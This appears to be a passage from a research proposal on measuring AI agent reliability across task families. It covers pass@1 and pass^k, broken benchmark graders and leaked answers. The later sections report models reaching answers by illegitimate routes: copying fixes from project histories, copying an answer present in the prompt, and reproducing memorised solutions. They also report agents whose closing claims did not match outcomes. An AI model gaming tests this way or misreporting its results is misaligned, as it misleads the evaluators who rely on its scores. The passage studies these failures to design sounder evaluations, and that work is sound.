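The ceiling view and local reliability make similar predictions for new families, so the researchers would tell them apart mainly by how training on a family affects the AI's dependability on that same family. If the AI remained undependable on some families even after heavy training on them, local reliability would be wrong.

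A pass^10 close to pass@1 favours the refinement view only if pass@1 is also high.

### Numbers that would count against each view

Cut-offs are partly a matter of judgment, so the researchers should publish them before the first run. The ones below are large enough for the study to detect.

Two results would count against the refinement view. The first is that first-exposure pass@1 rises by less than 10 points over the three generations, while scores on the first batch rise by at least 30 points after it is published. The second is a gain of less than 5 points on the sealed families after training on 90 others. In both cases, the whole 95% interval for the gain should lie below the cut-off, because a noisy result near zero is also compatible with a useful gain.

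Supporters of the ceiling view would need to name the score at which they expect first-exposure pass@1 to stop rising. If they named 60%, a score of 75% would count against their view, since its 95% interval would run from about 67% to 83%. A first-exposure pass^10 above 90%, with fewer than 5% of tasks never solved, would be strong evidence against a ceiling on task families of this kind.

The results would count against local reliability if training raised scores on the sealed families by at least half as much as on the trained ones. For example, if pass@1 rose by 40 points on new tasks from the trained families and by 25 points on the sealed families, most of the gain would have carried over.

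Many results would fall between these cut-offs. If the sealed families gained 8 points for every 40 gained on the trained ones, neither the refinement view nor local reliability would be quite right. A developer could still use that ratio and the results for 10, 30 and 90 families to estimate how many kinds of work a company would have to train its system on before it could trust the system on a new kind.

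### Why a ceiling can only be bounded

A study can show that a specific increase in training or computation produced no gain above a certain size, but not that a score will never rise. For example, if training on 90 families instead of 10 made no measured difference, with a standard error of 2 points, the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 3 points at the 95% level. Training on 900 families might still raise the score.

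Ten failures on a single task are also too few to show that a system never solves it, so the researchers should run every task with no successes another 49 times. If the system fails all 59 runs, its chance of solving the task is probably below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and no number of failures can show that the chance is zero.

Anyone who claims there is a ceiling also has to specify what they assume will stay the same. In 2024, there was good evidence that scaling up base models would not solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But extending that claim to all language models proved wrong within months, because o3 added test-time reasoning.

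### Broken tasks that look like a ceiling

If the grader rejects correct work, a task can go unsolved no matter how capable the model is. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The user cancels two bookings and asks for the total cost of any other flights. The agent adds $402 and $306 and correctly answers $708, but the grader requires 1628, which includes the cancelled flights.

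Such errors can be common. Cuadron and colleagues found them in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. If the grader rejected correct work on all 24, a perfect agent would solve 52% of the tasks every time and 48% never, which would look like a ceiling. Kirgis and colleagues estimate that errors and ambiguities had made frontier agents' pass^5 on these tasks nearly 50% too low. But removing the 24 tasks did not reliably improve consistency in the Princeton study, so bad tasks don't explain all the variation between runs.

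SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, shows how faulty tasks can affect a trend. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem.

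If no legitimate solution could pass the tests for those 82 problems, the highest legitimate score on the whole set would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that slowdown could easily have been mistaken for a limit of the models. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, and it audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the rest. But random samples can also have high error rates. *SALUS* (2026) reports errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, and 47 of those errors remained after the benchmark's makers updated it.

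OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, separately checked the whole set and put the unsolvable share at 15% to 24%. The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if OpenAI's estimate is right, they must have passed some broken ones. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, and models may have guessed or remembered details that other tests required.

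Checking only the tasks that models fail would push scores up, because tests that are too lenient would go uncorrected. Human reviewers in the proposed study should therefore examine a random sample of both passes and failures from every family, without knowing which model produced them.

### Leaked tasks that look like general ability

A model trained on the answers can appear to be good at unfamiliar problems. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem did not ask for. The model's chain of thought included a note that the software had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

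Answers can also leak during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Keeping tasks off the internet would not prevent this if the test environment contained the answer.

As a check suggested by the 31 near-impossible tasks, the researchers could add to each family a few tasks that nobody can solve from the information given, such as one that asks for an arbitrary code word stored only in the grader. A system that solved one would almost certainly have seen the answer or got into the grader. The researchers would leave these tasks out of the scores and discard the results for any family in which a system solved one.

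### One saved run

Public leaderboards often keep one result per task. Sediqin and colleagues checked such results by rerunning the grader on the saved work, tracing where the answer had come from, comparing the agent's closing claim with the outcome, and repeating the task five times. On Agents' Last Exam, only 19 of 84 recorded passes by five models survived all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 did, and 68 of the 180 changed between pass and fail over the five runs.

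GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect recorded score on a medical task that required it to calculate a value, but the prompt happened to include the answer, and Sol had copied it. In five more runs, it passed three times and failed twice. On its own, the recorded pass would have counted as evidence that Sol could do the calculation dependably.

When Sediqin and colleagues repeated all the tasks, those recorded as passes tended to do worse and those recorded as failures tended to do better, as we would expect from chance. The average over all tasks hardly changed. One run per task can therefore give a fair estimate of pass@1 without showing which tasks a model always or never solves. But the average can also mislead if a company can choose which run to publish. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6.0 points between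 runs, which is as large as the six-month improvement on the same benchmark.

Five runs may also be too few. In one set of repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave varying results on 22 of 87 tasks. In another set, with the same settings and 50 of those tasks, it varied on 23. If the 50 had been chosen at random, we would expect about 13. Sediqin and colleagues do not explain the difference. A company's service might behave differently from one week to the next, so the researchers should spread each model's ten runs over several weeks, alternating between the old model and the new one, to avoid mistaking a temporary change in the service for progress between generations.
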